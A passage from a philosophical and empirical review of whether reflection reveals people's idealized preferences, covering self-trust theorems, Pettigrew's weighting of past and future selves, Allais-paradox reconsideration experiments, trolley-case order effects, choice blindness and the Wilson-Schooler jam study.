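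P<sub>now</sub>(A | P<sub>later</sub>(A) > p) is at least about p.

If the reasoner learned that it would later be more than 80 percent sure of a claim, it would now be at least about 80 percent sure of it.

The word "roughly" is needed because of an odd exception. Consider the sentence "My later probability for this sentence will be below 80 percent." If the reasoner's later probability is above 80 percent, the sentence is false, and the present reasoner should not believe it. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the present reasoner slightly imprecise information about its later probabilities.

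The self-trust theorem shows that a limited reasoner can have systematic grounds for trusting its later conclusions without being ideal or knowing what those conclusions will be. But the guarantee applies in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that they have only poor bounds on how long that is, so someone who has a week to choose a career can't rely on it. Their algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about.

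### Why the results don't carry over to preferences

All these results about trust concern beliefs, which the facts can show to be right or wrong. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) measures the inaccuracy of an opinion by comparing it with how the world is. The weather shows whether the friend was right about rain, and a proof can show whether the logical inductor was right about a claim in arithmetic. To apply these results to preferences, we would need something to check preferences against.

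If moral realists are right that there are facts about what is worth wanting, a change in preferences can be a way of learning them, and a person can ask whether their later self will know more. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) considers a solution of this kind, on which there is one true set of values, but finds its objectivism implausibly strong. On the constitutive reading, a person's idealized preferences are themselves the standard, so nothing further could show them to be accurate.

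The results do apply to beliefs *about* preferences. Whether Fred would enjoy pineapple is an ordinary factual question, so his present estimate should be the average of the estimates he expects to have later. The results therefore apply to predicting preferences, but they leave open whether a correctly predicted preference has any authority.

Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows that predicting a later preference can be very different from having reason to trust it. Deborah wants a child but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She also knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and prefer having had them to having waited and had a healthier child. She can predict this preference with great confidence, and there is nothing corrupt about it, since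 it comes from a parent's love, but it still seems a bad reason not to wait.

A person's later preferences may also depend on her choice, and she may regret whichever option she takes. Cheragh has been planning a great novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book will fall short of them and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

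Even a rule requiring present preferences to match the average of expected later ones would be too easy to satisfy. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the woman in the toy example hears *f* or *g* each time. If she starts with a weight of 0.5, she expects an average weight of 0.5 at every later date, so she satisfies the rule. But each later weight depends entirely on the coin tosses, and she has no reason to prefer it to her current one.

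### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. One of his main examples is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. Conservation suits her present values, and she would find police work frustrating. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and as a police officer she would come to care more about conformity. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now.

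Pettigrew gives no figures here, so suppose that Aneri now values conservation at 8 and police work at 3, and that after police training she would value police work at 8.5. If only her later values count, she should join the police, because police work scores 8.5 and conservation scores 8. If her present and later values count equally, she should choose conservation, because police work scores only 5.75, while conservation still scores 8 since that job would leave her values unchanged. She should join the police only if her present values get less than about 9 percent of the weight.

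The calculation depends on comparing the numbers assigned to two different selves. Doubling all the numbers for Aneri's future police self would not change that self's preferences, but police work would then average 10 and the recommendation would switch. Pettigrew considers several ways to put selves on a common scale. One sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, which is simple but gives a self who hardly cares about the outcome as much influence as one who cares desperately.

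Setting the weights is harder still, and Pettigrew devotes the second part of the book to it. For years Blandine wanted to be a musician in a band, but recently she lost all interest and committed herself to physics. If her past selves have much weight, she may have to join a band that no longer appeals to her. Fernando wants to promise part of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. If his later selves have much weight, he should not commit the money now.

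This is better than automatically deferring to a later self, because it lets Aneri see exactly how much her decision depends on values she doesn't yet have. But she still has to choose the weights with her present judgment. If she distrusts the person she would become, she will give that person little weight, and she can't use the formula to check whether her distrust is fair.

### The gain from refining values

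*Learning the Value of Value Learning* avoids many of these difficulties by dealing with a smaller change. Its agents work out how their existing values apply to a more detailed description of an option, rather than acquiring new values. Formally, an agent replaces an act A with two more specific versions, "A and B<sub>1</sub>" and "A and B<sub>2</sub>", and gives them values u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub>. The agent knows beforehand how likely various values are but not which ones it will settle on.

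The main theorem concerns an agent that refines the option it currently likes best. Let V<sub>0</sub> be the value of the best option before refinement and V<sub>1</sub> its value afterwards. Then

E[V<sub>1</sub>] > V<sub>0</sub>.

The proof uses the fact that the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than their average. Suppose the woman who values a holiday in Norway at 10 thinks about the seasons and decides that a summer holiday there is worth 13 and a winter one 7. If she was equally likely to go in either season, the average is still 10, but she can now choose summer and get 13.

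The theorem assumes the refinement reflection principle, which rules out expecting more thought to raise or lower an option's value on average. It also requires that the woman think the two versions might differ in value, and that she be able to choose between them. It wouldn't help her to learn that a sunny week is worth 13 and a rainy one 7, since she can't choose the weather. The gain is what she should *expect* given her present beliefs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that she will be better off.

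A related theorem covers conflicts between values. Suppose a doctor with a dying patient seems to have to choose between honesty and kindness. The doctor might divide "tell him the truth" into more specific options and find that asking the man how much he wants to know is more honest than lying, and kinder than either lying or telling him outright. The doctor would then not need to decide how much honesty is worth relative to kindness. The theorem shows that dividing options this way has some chance of finding such an option, but only if the agent's beliefs already allow that one might exist, so it mostly makes the doctor's existing hope explicit.

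The main theorem assumes that thinking costs almost nothing. A further result allows each round of refinement to have a fixed cost, provided that the expected gains fall with each round and approach zero. The agent should then continue as long as the expected gain from the next round is at least the cost. If the woman expects gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 from successive rounds and each round costs her 1, she should stop after two, with an expected net gain of 2.5.

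This advice is sensible for planning a holiday but harder to follow in moral reflection, where the gains from further thought may not shrink in this way. Someone can go over familiar considerations for months with little benefit and then meet one argument that greatly changes their view. A bounded reasoner also has to estimate the gain from thoughts they haven't had yet, which itself takes thought.

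The paper covers changes that make a person's existing commitments more precise. It explicitly leaves out transformative experiences, which can change what people care about most. The woman planning a trip to Norway can usually tell that she is only making her commitments more precise. Sen's housewife, who believes that a woman's place is to serve, could refine that commitment for years, deciding which kinds of service matter most and when, without ever asking whether she should have it.

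## Experiments in which people reconsider their own choices

Psychologists and economists have tested a limited form of reflection by showing people where two of their own choices conflict and letting them choose again. If people resolve such conflicts in a stable direction that they endorse, their later choices may be a better guide to their idealized preferences than their first ones. Most of these experiments use lotteries, because researchers can say exactly when choices between lotteries conflict.

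### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous conflict of this kind. A person first chooses between A and B, and then between C and D:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing
- C: an 11 percent chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10 percent chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

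Many people choose A and D. According to The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010), a blog post that doubles Allais's original amounts, over half the people Allais asked did so, though only about a third of the blogger's own students do. To see the conflict, suppose that one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
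| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they make no difference to either choice. Weber observes in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* that the second pair is the first pair without a shared 89 percent chance of $1 million. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Someone who ignores tickets 12 to 100 should therefore choose A and C, or B and D.

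Leonard Savage, the statistician who wrote about betting on digits of pi, made this requirement an axiom of his theory and called it the *sure-thing principle*. The closely related *independence axiom* says that if a person prefers lottery p to lottery q, mixing both with the same third lottery r should not reverse the preference:

p ≻ q ⇒ λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r.

Here p is $1 million for certain, q is a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, and λ is 0.11. If r is $1 million, the two mixtures are A and B. If r is nothing, they are C and D. A person who chooses A and D therefore can't be maximizing expected utility, however they value each sum.

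Savage himself chose A and D when Allais asked him. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he then convinced himself he had made an error and switched from D to C. Allais thought the original choices were not a mistake, because a rational person may value certainty, and only A offers it. Mongin (2017) points out in *Allais Paradox* that economists came to treat the example as evidence about how people actually choose, although Allais had meant it as an argument about how rational people may choose. Mongin wants to revive Allais's reading.

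### Giving people arguments

If Savage's change of mind was typical, other people should change their choices once they understand the axiom. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people imaginary choices like Allais's. Those who violated the axiom then read Savage's case for it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's case for violating it. Few changed their minds, and violating the axiom remained the most common response.

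In a second experiment, participants read the arguments for and against the axiom before choosing. They rated the argument against it as more convincing, but in the Allais problem most of them then obeyed the axiom. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call this result puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*.

The first experiment is weak evidence because it involved only 29 people making imaginary choices, but later researchers repeated it with 147 people and real money and got a similar result. Sixty people violated the axiom at first, and 32 of them obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who obeyed it at first, 33 violated it after reading Allais's. Each argument persuaded many people, but the number violating the axiom only went from 60 to 61, so the group as a whole did not move toward it.

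The arguments did change which violations people made. Some people had originally chosen the opposite pair, B and C, which also violates the axiom but which neither Savage nor Allais defended. Most of them switched to obeying the axiom, and afterwards 50 of the 61 violations were of Allais's kind. Reflection seems to have removed many of the violations that nobody had given a reason for. But each person read only the case against their own choice, so the experiment can't show what they would have thought after weighing both sides.

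### Letting people choose their own rules

People may feel pressure to agree with an experimenter's argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this pressure by confronting people with rules they had picked themselves. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, who could win real money.

Participants first saw six axioms, drawn as simple rules about colored circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each one, they decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which the researchers had designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and their own choices. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

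Under one rule, removing an option nobody picked shouldn't change the choice among the rest. Suppose a student picks a 20 percent chance of $10 over a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $7, but switches to the $6 lottery when the $7 lottery is removed. The $7 lottery offered less money than the $10 lottery at the same odds, so it may have made the $10 lottery look better by comparison.

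Participants picked the axioms about 85 percent of the time. They picked rules that required the opposite only about 10 percent of the time, so they were not just accepting whatever rule they saw. But people who had picked an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had not picked it.

There were 468 conflicts between the axioms people had picked and the choices they made:

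| What the rule requires | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice each time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore the removal of an unchosen option | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C (*transitivity*) | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a change in an outcome both lotteries share | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Ignore a third lottery mixed equally into both (independence) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
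| Take the lottery with better chances throughout (*dominance*) | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both their choices and the rule, or made changes that still left a conflict. Overall, they corrected their choices much more often than they gave up the rule. They left somewhat more conflicts alone toward the end, so tiredness may explain some of these.

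Support for independence was weaker than the overall figure suggests. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested that axiom online with 500 people. When participants found that their choices conflicted with the axiom, they changed the choices to fit it 31 percent of the time and gave up the axiom 24 percent of the time. Some had also picked the opposite rule, which no sensible person would want to follow, and they changed their choices to fit that rule 31 percent of the time and gave it up 22 percent of the time. Many participants may simply have been making their answers consistent.

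The online participants also took a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to satisfy independence about twice as often as they changed them to violate it. Those who scored above average made both kinds of change about equally often. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that more reflective people settle on independence.

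In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about unchosen options. They found that people wanted to follow all the axioms but treated only violations of that rule and of transitivity as mistakes. They suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. If so, people who leave a conflict unresolved may be confused about the axiom rather than rejecting it after careful thought.

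### Reconsidering investments for retirement

Benjamin and colleagues let people discover conflicts between their choices without stating the axioms. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary investments that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. The students saw the same decision in several formats. For example, one format showed a 50 percent chance of a further 50 percent chance of some income, and another showed the equivalent 25 percent chance. If a student chose differently in the two formats, the program displayed the choices side by side, and the student said whether it made sense for them to differ. Students also answered a similar question about many pairs of choices that matched.

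Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. They revised 46 percent of the inconsistent pairs so that the choices matched, but changed only 1.9 percent of the pairs that already matched. Between their first choices and the end of the second visit, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of the possible number. Circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent.

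One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Students sometimes chose differently after turning down a safe investment than they did when they had never been offered it. This inconsistency occurred at a rate of 13.9 percent at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. Benjamin and colleagues think some people may really care about what they gave up. The result also suggests that the students weren't removing every inconsistency just to please the researchers.

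The second visit also shows whether students revised their choices in a stable direction. The typical student had six inconsistencies at the start of the first visit and two by the end. Some inconsistencies had returned by the second visit, though fewer than at the start of the first, and the typical student finished with one. Among students who saw the same sums of money on both visits, 72.5 percent of first choices were the same each time, compared with 77.7 percent of reconsidered ones. This gain is modest next to the fall in inconsistencies, and students can be consistent within each visit even if their preferences change between visits.

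When students explained why they had revised a choice, 46 percent of the answers were that they had made a mistake, and another 38 percent were "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms, and they may be right. But students who gave the second answer may have formed a new preference during the experiment rather than corrected a mistake. Such explanations are also fallible, since experimenters have led people to defend choices they never made.

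Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording may have encouraged consistency. The program told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another in a second, and it labeled equivalent options with the same letters. They now recommend saying "and" instead of "but."

### Why the older and newer results differ

Part of the difference comes from which axioms the researchers tested. Much of the older work tested independence, and Nielsen and Rehbeck also got weak results for that axiom. The older and newer results are more consistent for transitivity. In 1969 Tversky found that students often made circular choices but accepted transitivity when he pointed out the circularity.

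Benjamin and colleagues got more agreement partly by dividing independence into six simpler requirements. They proved that these requirements, together with transitivity and two technical assumptions, imply all of expected utility theory. Someone who accepts all of them therefore cannot consistently choose both A and D. But someone who is sure of A and D can instead doubt one of the requirements. The students kept violating the requirement about a safe option they had turned down, which is at least close to Allais's concern with certainty.

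The studies also differed in the reasons they gave people. Slovic and Tversky supplied reasons both for following the axiom and for breaking it, while Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people a simple rule and no reason to break it. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that a simple rule can be seductive when nobody mentions its possible drawbacks.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment to deal with this problem. They tested four axioms on 237 people in Bonn and left out the absurd opposite rules, which may have made the real axioms look good. They also showed what both lotteries would pay on the same draw, so that people could see what they might regret. In one case, the draws work out as follows:

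| Share of draws | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first has a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent, so the first is better by the dominance rule. But in 20 percent of draws, someone who chooses the first gets nothing and sees that the second would have paid €30. A person who would hate that might knowingly choose the second.

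With these changes, people picked the axioms only 61 percent of the time. Herweg and colleagues looked at how each person treated each axiom. In about a quarter of these cases, the person clearly broke the axiom, either deliberately or by mistake. About 70 percent of these violations were deliberate, but for dominance, mistakes were about as common as deliberate violations.

However, the definition of a deliberate violation is broad. It covers anyone who broke an axiom, kept breaking it after the review and did not endorse it at the end. That includes someone who turned down the rule at the start because she likes to choose for herself, then left her answers alone because she was tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method has the opposite bias. It lets people revise only if they picked the rule in the first place, which excludes the people most likely to reject the axiom on purpose.

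### Moral judgments

Moral psychologists usually compare groups of people who have reflected in different ways. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene did this in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012). Their participants read about a brother and sister who have consensual sex, use contraception and come to no harm. Some read a strong argument that this was acceptable: disgust at incest evolved because incest tends to produce unhealthy children, and this couple took care not to conceive. Others read a weak argument that it was acceptable because it increased the amount of love in the world.

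When people had to answer at once, it made little difference whether they had read the strong or the weak argument for accepting incest. When they had to think for a couple of minutes first, the strong argument made them more accepting than the weak one did. So a little reflection can make people more sensitive to the quality of an argument, which reflective equilibrium requires. But the researchers decided which argument was strong, and both arguments were on the same side. A good argument that incest damages trust within families might have moved people the other way.

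Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman studied a more specific kind of reflection in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), which reports seven experiments with 6,261 people. The *veil of ignorance*, an idea best known from Rawls, means asking what you would want if you didn't know which of the people affected you would be. In the footbridge case, participants imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people involved. Pushing the large man would then give them a five in six chance of survival, compared with one in six if nobody pushed him. Participants then answered the usual question of whether it is acceptable to push him, and they were more likely to approve than people who had not done the exercise. When real money was at stake, the same kind of exercise led people to give more to a more effective charity.

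The veil-of-ignorance exercise is a small idealization procedure. It removes favoritism, much as Firth did in describing his ideal observer, and it evidently affects the judgments people make afterward. But it also turns a question about what one person may do to another into a question about the odds of survival. Someone who thinks the man has a right not to be pushed can object that the exercise leaves out what matters. The results show which judgments this kind of reasoning leads to, but people still have to decide whether it is the right way to reflect.

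### Whether consistent preferences lie underneath

Economists who call a choice a mistake often assume that the person had consistent preferences and that some error kept them from acting on these. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden rejected this assumption in 2016 because they saw no general reason to believe that each error-prone person has a rational agent with consistent preferences inside them. On their view, Savage may have had two conflicting reactions and then formed a new preference that fitted his theory, rather than discovering on reflection a hidden preference for C.

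In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) presents an objection to these theories as a dilemma. If informed preferences are real attitudes, psychology gives little reason to think people have consistent ones. If they are only what someone would want in imaginary circumstances, they may have little to do with that person's welfare.

Fumagalli replies that a theory can require preferences to be informed and reasonably consistent without claiming that an inner agent holds them. He also thinks that satisfying such preferences tends to serve people's welfare better. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, and then A for C, which would leave her with C again and less money.

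The example shows why she should get rid of the circle in her preferences but leaves open which of the three preferences to reverse. Reversing any one of them would remove the circle, and each reversal would put a different option first. An inner agent would have settled which reversal was right, but without one she has to choose among them herself.

Fumagalli also appeals to an approach developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice varies with irrelevant features of the situation, they don't rank the options, unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about them. This approach doesn't assume an inner agent, but it leaves many comparisons undecided for people whose choices vary a lot. Fumagalli accepts such limits.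 He defends theories based on the information and judgment people can actually have, and thinks the critics cast doubt on theories that require complete information and unlimited powers of thought.

Benjamin and colleagues hope that their experiment brings people closer to ideal conditions of this kind, and cite Railton's theory in support. They also acknowledge that better conditions might not produce better preferences. Suppose a woman underestimates both how long she will live and how fast her savings will grow. The errors cancel out, and she saves about the right amount. If she corrects only the second error, she will save too little.

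An hour or two of reconsideration can therefore show that a person gives up a preference after noticing a particular conflict. This is some evidence that their ideal self would not have it either. It is weaker evidence about what the ideal self would want instead, especially when there are several ways to resolve the conflict. A laboratory session also teaches people very little about the lives they are choosing between, so a twenty-year-old can make all her retirement choices consistent without knowing what it is like to be seventy.

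## Experiments in which irrelevant factors change the outcome of reflection

Participants in the lottery experiments could see the conflict they had to resolve, but other influences on reflection are harder to notice. People would not count these influences as reasons even if they noticed them. For example, nobody would argue that an act is wrong because they had thought about a different act first. Someone predicting what they would conclude after more thought will probably consider the arguments but not these influences, so the prediction may be wrong even if they judge every argument correctly.

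### Two trolley cases in either order

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other groups.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then ran a larger study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), comparing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two trolley cases on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was the familiar case of diverting the trolley with a switch. The other involved either pushing a hiker into the trolley's path or dropping someone there through a trapdoor.

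People who saw the switch case first rated it 3.2 on average, while those who saw it second rated it 4.2, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Ratings of the push case changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Apparently, people who had just condemned pushing felt some pressure to condemn the switch as well, while people who had approved of the switch still condemned pushing. Of the people who saw the switch case first, 24 percent gave both cases the same rating, compared with 45 percent of those who saw the push case first. The researchers assigned the order at random, so for at least a fifth of participants, the order must have determined whether they rated the two cases the same.

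Expertise did not reduce the effect of order. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases equally when the switch case came first, and 56 percent did when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42 to 52 percent, but with only 99 specialists, the difference between the groups may be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem were no less affected than the rest.

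Half the participants also received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions of each case. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for everyone else. The instructions made them less likely to rate the two cases equally (39 percent did, compared with 54 percent of the others), but the order of the cases affected their judgments as much as everyone else's.

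The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One program will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everybody. When the descriptions mentioned how many people would be saved, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble. When equivalent descriptions mentioned how many would die, 79 percent chose it. The figures for non-philosophers were 43 and 83 percent.

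David Mandel has suggested that people may be responding sensibly to the wording. If "200 people will be saved" means *at least* 200, the safe program is better than it looks, and if "600 people will die" means at least 600, it is worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect whenever people read it. But people who saw a second disaster with the opposite wording gave answers closer to those the first wording encouraged.

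These results are more secure than some others that people used to cite alongside them, such as the claim that a clean smell alters moral judgments. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, notes that research on such subtle cues has had spectacular replication failures, while research on framing still looks solid. Philosophers may also have some advantage on other tasks. In a later test of five biases, described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found that expert ethicists were subject to some of the biases but did slightly better than laypeople.

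### From judgments to principles

An effect on one rating might not matter much if people's principles stayed the same. In the 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore also asked about the *doctrine of double effect*, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. The doctrine is the standard defense of treating the switch and push cases differently.

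Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a blog post about the results, reports that 62 percent of philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw the push case first. The researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether a reckless act is worse when it happens to cause harm. The doctrine was endorsed by 70 percent of philosophers when both orders favored distinguishing the cases in each pair, and by 28 percent when both favored treating them alike. Every philosopher had seen all the cases before being asked about the doctrine, so the two groups had the same information.

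One of the blog's readers, Jeremy Pierce, objected that finding a principle to fit one's judgments is a proper way to do ethics. This is right, since reflective equilibrium recommends it, but the method gives no protection if the judgments themselves came from the order of the cases. Another reader, Sam Rickless, offered a more charitable explanation of the order effect. The switch case involves both diverting a threat and actively causing a death, and seeing the push case first may draw attention to the second feature. If so, people are responding to something relevant, but the weight they give it still depends on the order of the cases.

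The effect on the doctrine did not reappear in the larger study. In 2015, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the switch case first and 62 percent after seeing it second. The margin of error rules out a 16-point effect like the earlier one under the new conditions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the questionnaire had changed, and that only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original. The study did show that the principles people endorse can depend on which cases they happen to see. Among philosophers who had seen the trapdoor case, 32 percent said that harming someone face to face was morally *better* than harming them less directly, compared with 22 percent of those who had seen the push case.

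The evidence is therefore strong that order affects judgments about particular cases, and mixed on whether it also affects principles.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 students pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used a card trick to hand over the other one. According to the textbook chapter *Thinking and Intelligence*, the students noticed only 13 percent of the swaps immediately and mentioned about 10 percent more afterwards. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

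Preferences between strangers' faces may be too slight to remember, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same kind of trick on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked how far they agreed with twelve statements. Some were general principles, and others concerned current controversies such as large-scale government monitoring of e-mail. A slip of paper then came away from the questionnaire and exposed reworded statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should be allowed to.

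Participants read out some of their answers and explained them. They corrected, or later said they had suspected, a little under half of the reversed answers, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals. Participants noticed reversals of extreme answers more often than reversals of moderate ones, but they still missed almost a third of those at the very ends of the scale.

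The researchers then gave transcripts of the explanations to three judges who did not know the original answers. Based on the judges' unanimous verdicts, 53 percent of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Another explanation is that people notice the swap and keep quiet, or trust the questionnaire more than their own memory. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) point out that people may detect a swap but not report it because they are reluctant to tell an experimenter about a trick. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), people reported more mismatches when they were given signs that the experimenter was careless. So the detection rates partly measure trust. But trust doesn't easily explain why people argue for the swapped answers, since someone who politely accepts a clerical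 error has no need to defend it at length.

Other studies have found very different detection rates. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers on political issues during a Swedish election. The participants detected no more than 22 percent of the changes. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test online in Argentina. The 3,106 people who completed it detected 45 percent of the changes.

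The Argentine team also told participants, falsely, that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. Voting intentions changed for 5 percent of them and 3.9 percent of a control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The Swedish study had found that voting intentions did change. Participants in Argentina were also less confident in altered answers than in real ones, even when they didn't ask to correct them. Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that participants unconsciously detected the changes. But the program always moved altered answers close to the middle of the scale, and people are usually less confident about lukewarm opinions, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the drop in confidence.

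### Whether the false preference lasts

Briefly accepting a wrong answer would have little bearing on idealized preferences if people then returned to their original views. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether swaps also affect later choices and ratings, and found that people came to prefer the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. But in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) noted that people in this line of work had first rated each pair immediately after the swap, always starting with the face they had supposedly chosen, so the order of the ratings could have produced the effect.

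Taya and colleagues removed the flaw and tested 32 people in Singapore, 25 of whom completed a second set of ratings about two weeks later. A few minutes after the choices, people still rated the face they had chosen above the one they had rejected. The gap was 0.91 standard deviations when they had explained their real choice, 0.68 when they had explained nothing and 0.38 when they had defended the wrong face. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.58, 0.54 and 0.55, so the effect of explaining had disappeared.

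Changes in political opinions lasted longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested 140 people and then repeated the experiment with 232. Participants marked their opinions on a 100-point scale, and a tablet moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. Some participants only had to read the altered answers aloud, while others also had to give reasons for them. All participants answered the same questions again a few minutes later and about a week later.

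Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. Their later opinions on those questions moved toward the false answer by these amounts:

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Read the answer aloud | about 20 points | about 10 points |
| Also gave reasons for it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

A week later, participants still held the opposite of their original opinion on over 40 percent of the altered answers they had accepted. On unaltered answers, opinions had switched sides 12 percent of the time in the first experiment and 17 percent in the second.

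The table exaggerates the effect on the average person because it leaves out everyone who corrected the altered answer, and those people tended to have stronger opinions. Comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones avoids this problem, since the tablet randomly selected which to alter. By that comparison, the shift after a week was only about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

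The apparent effect of giving reasons has a similar weakness. People who had to give reasons corrected about 55 percent of the altered answers, compared with about 45 percent for those who didn't. The people who accepted altered answers despite having to give reasons may have been more easily swayed to begin with, which would make giving reasons look more powerful than it is. When Strandberg and colleagues also included corrected answers, neither experiment showed a clear difference between the two groups. Time spent talking also made no difference to how far people moved after accepting a false answer.

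Strandberg and colleagues don't think their participants were irrational. What looks like a record of a person's own opinion is some evidence of what they think, and it may be reasonable for them to give it some weight. This is a good defense, but it also means that a person can reason sensibly from a false belief about their own values and end up with different values.

A choice may affect people's preferences even when they have no false belief about it. In a small experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, participants continued to prefer faces they had supposedly chosen even after learning that the choice had been random. By contrast, *Does choice change preferences?* used lotteries with real money in a large preregistered experiment and found no sign that choosing an option makes people like it more. The results may differ because faces and opinions are more open to interpretation than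 sums of money.

### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

In these experiments, the disturbance came from outside the person's reasoning. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found a disturbance in the reasoning itself.

*Thinking Too Much* (1991) reports an experiment in which 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked from very good to very bad. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The average correlation between students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for those who had not analyzed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

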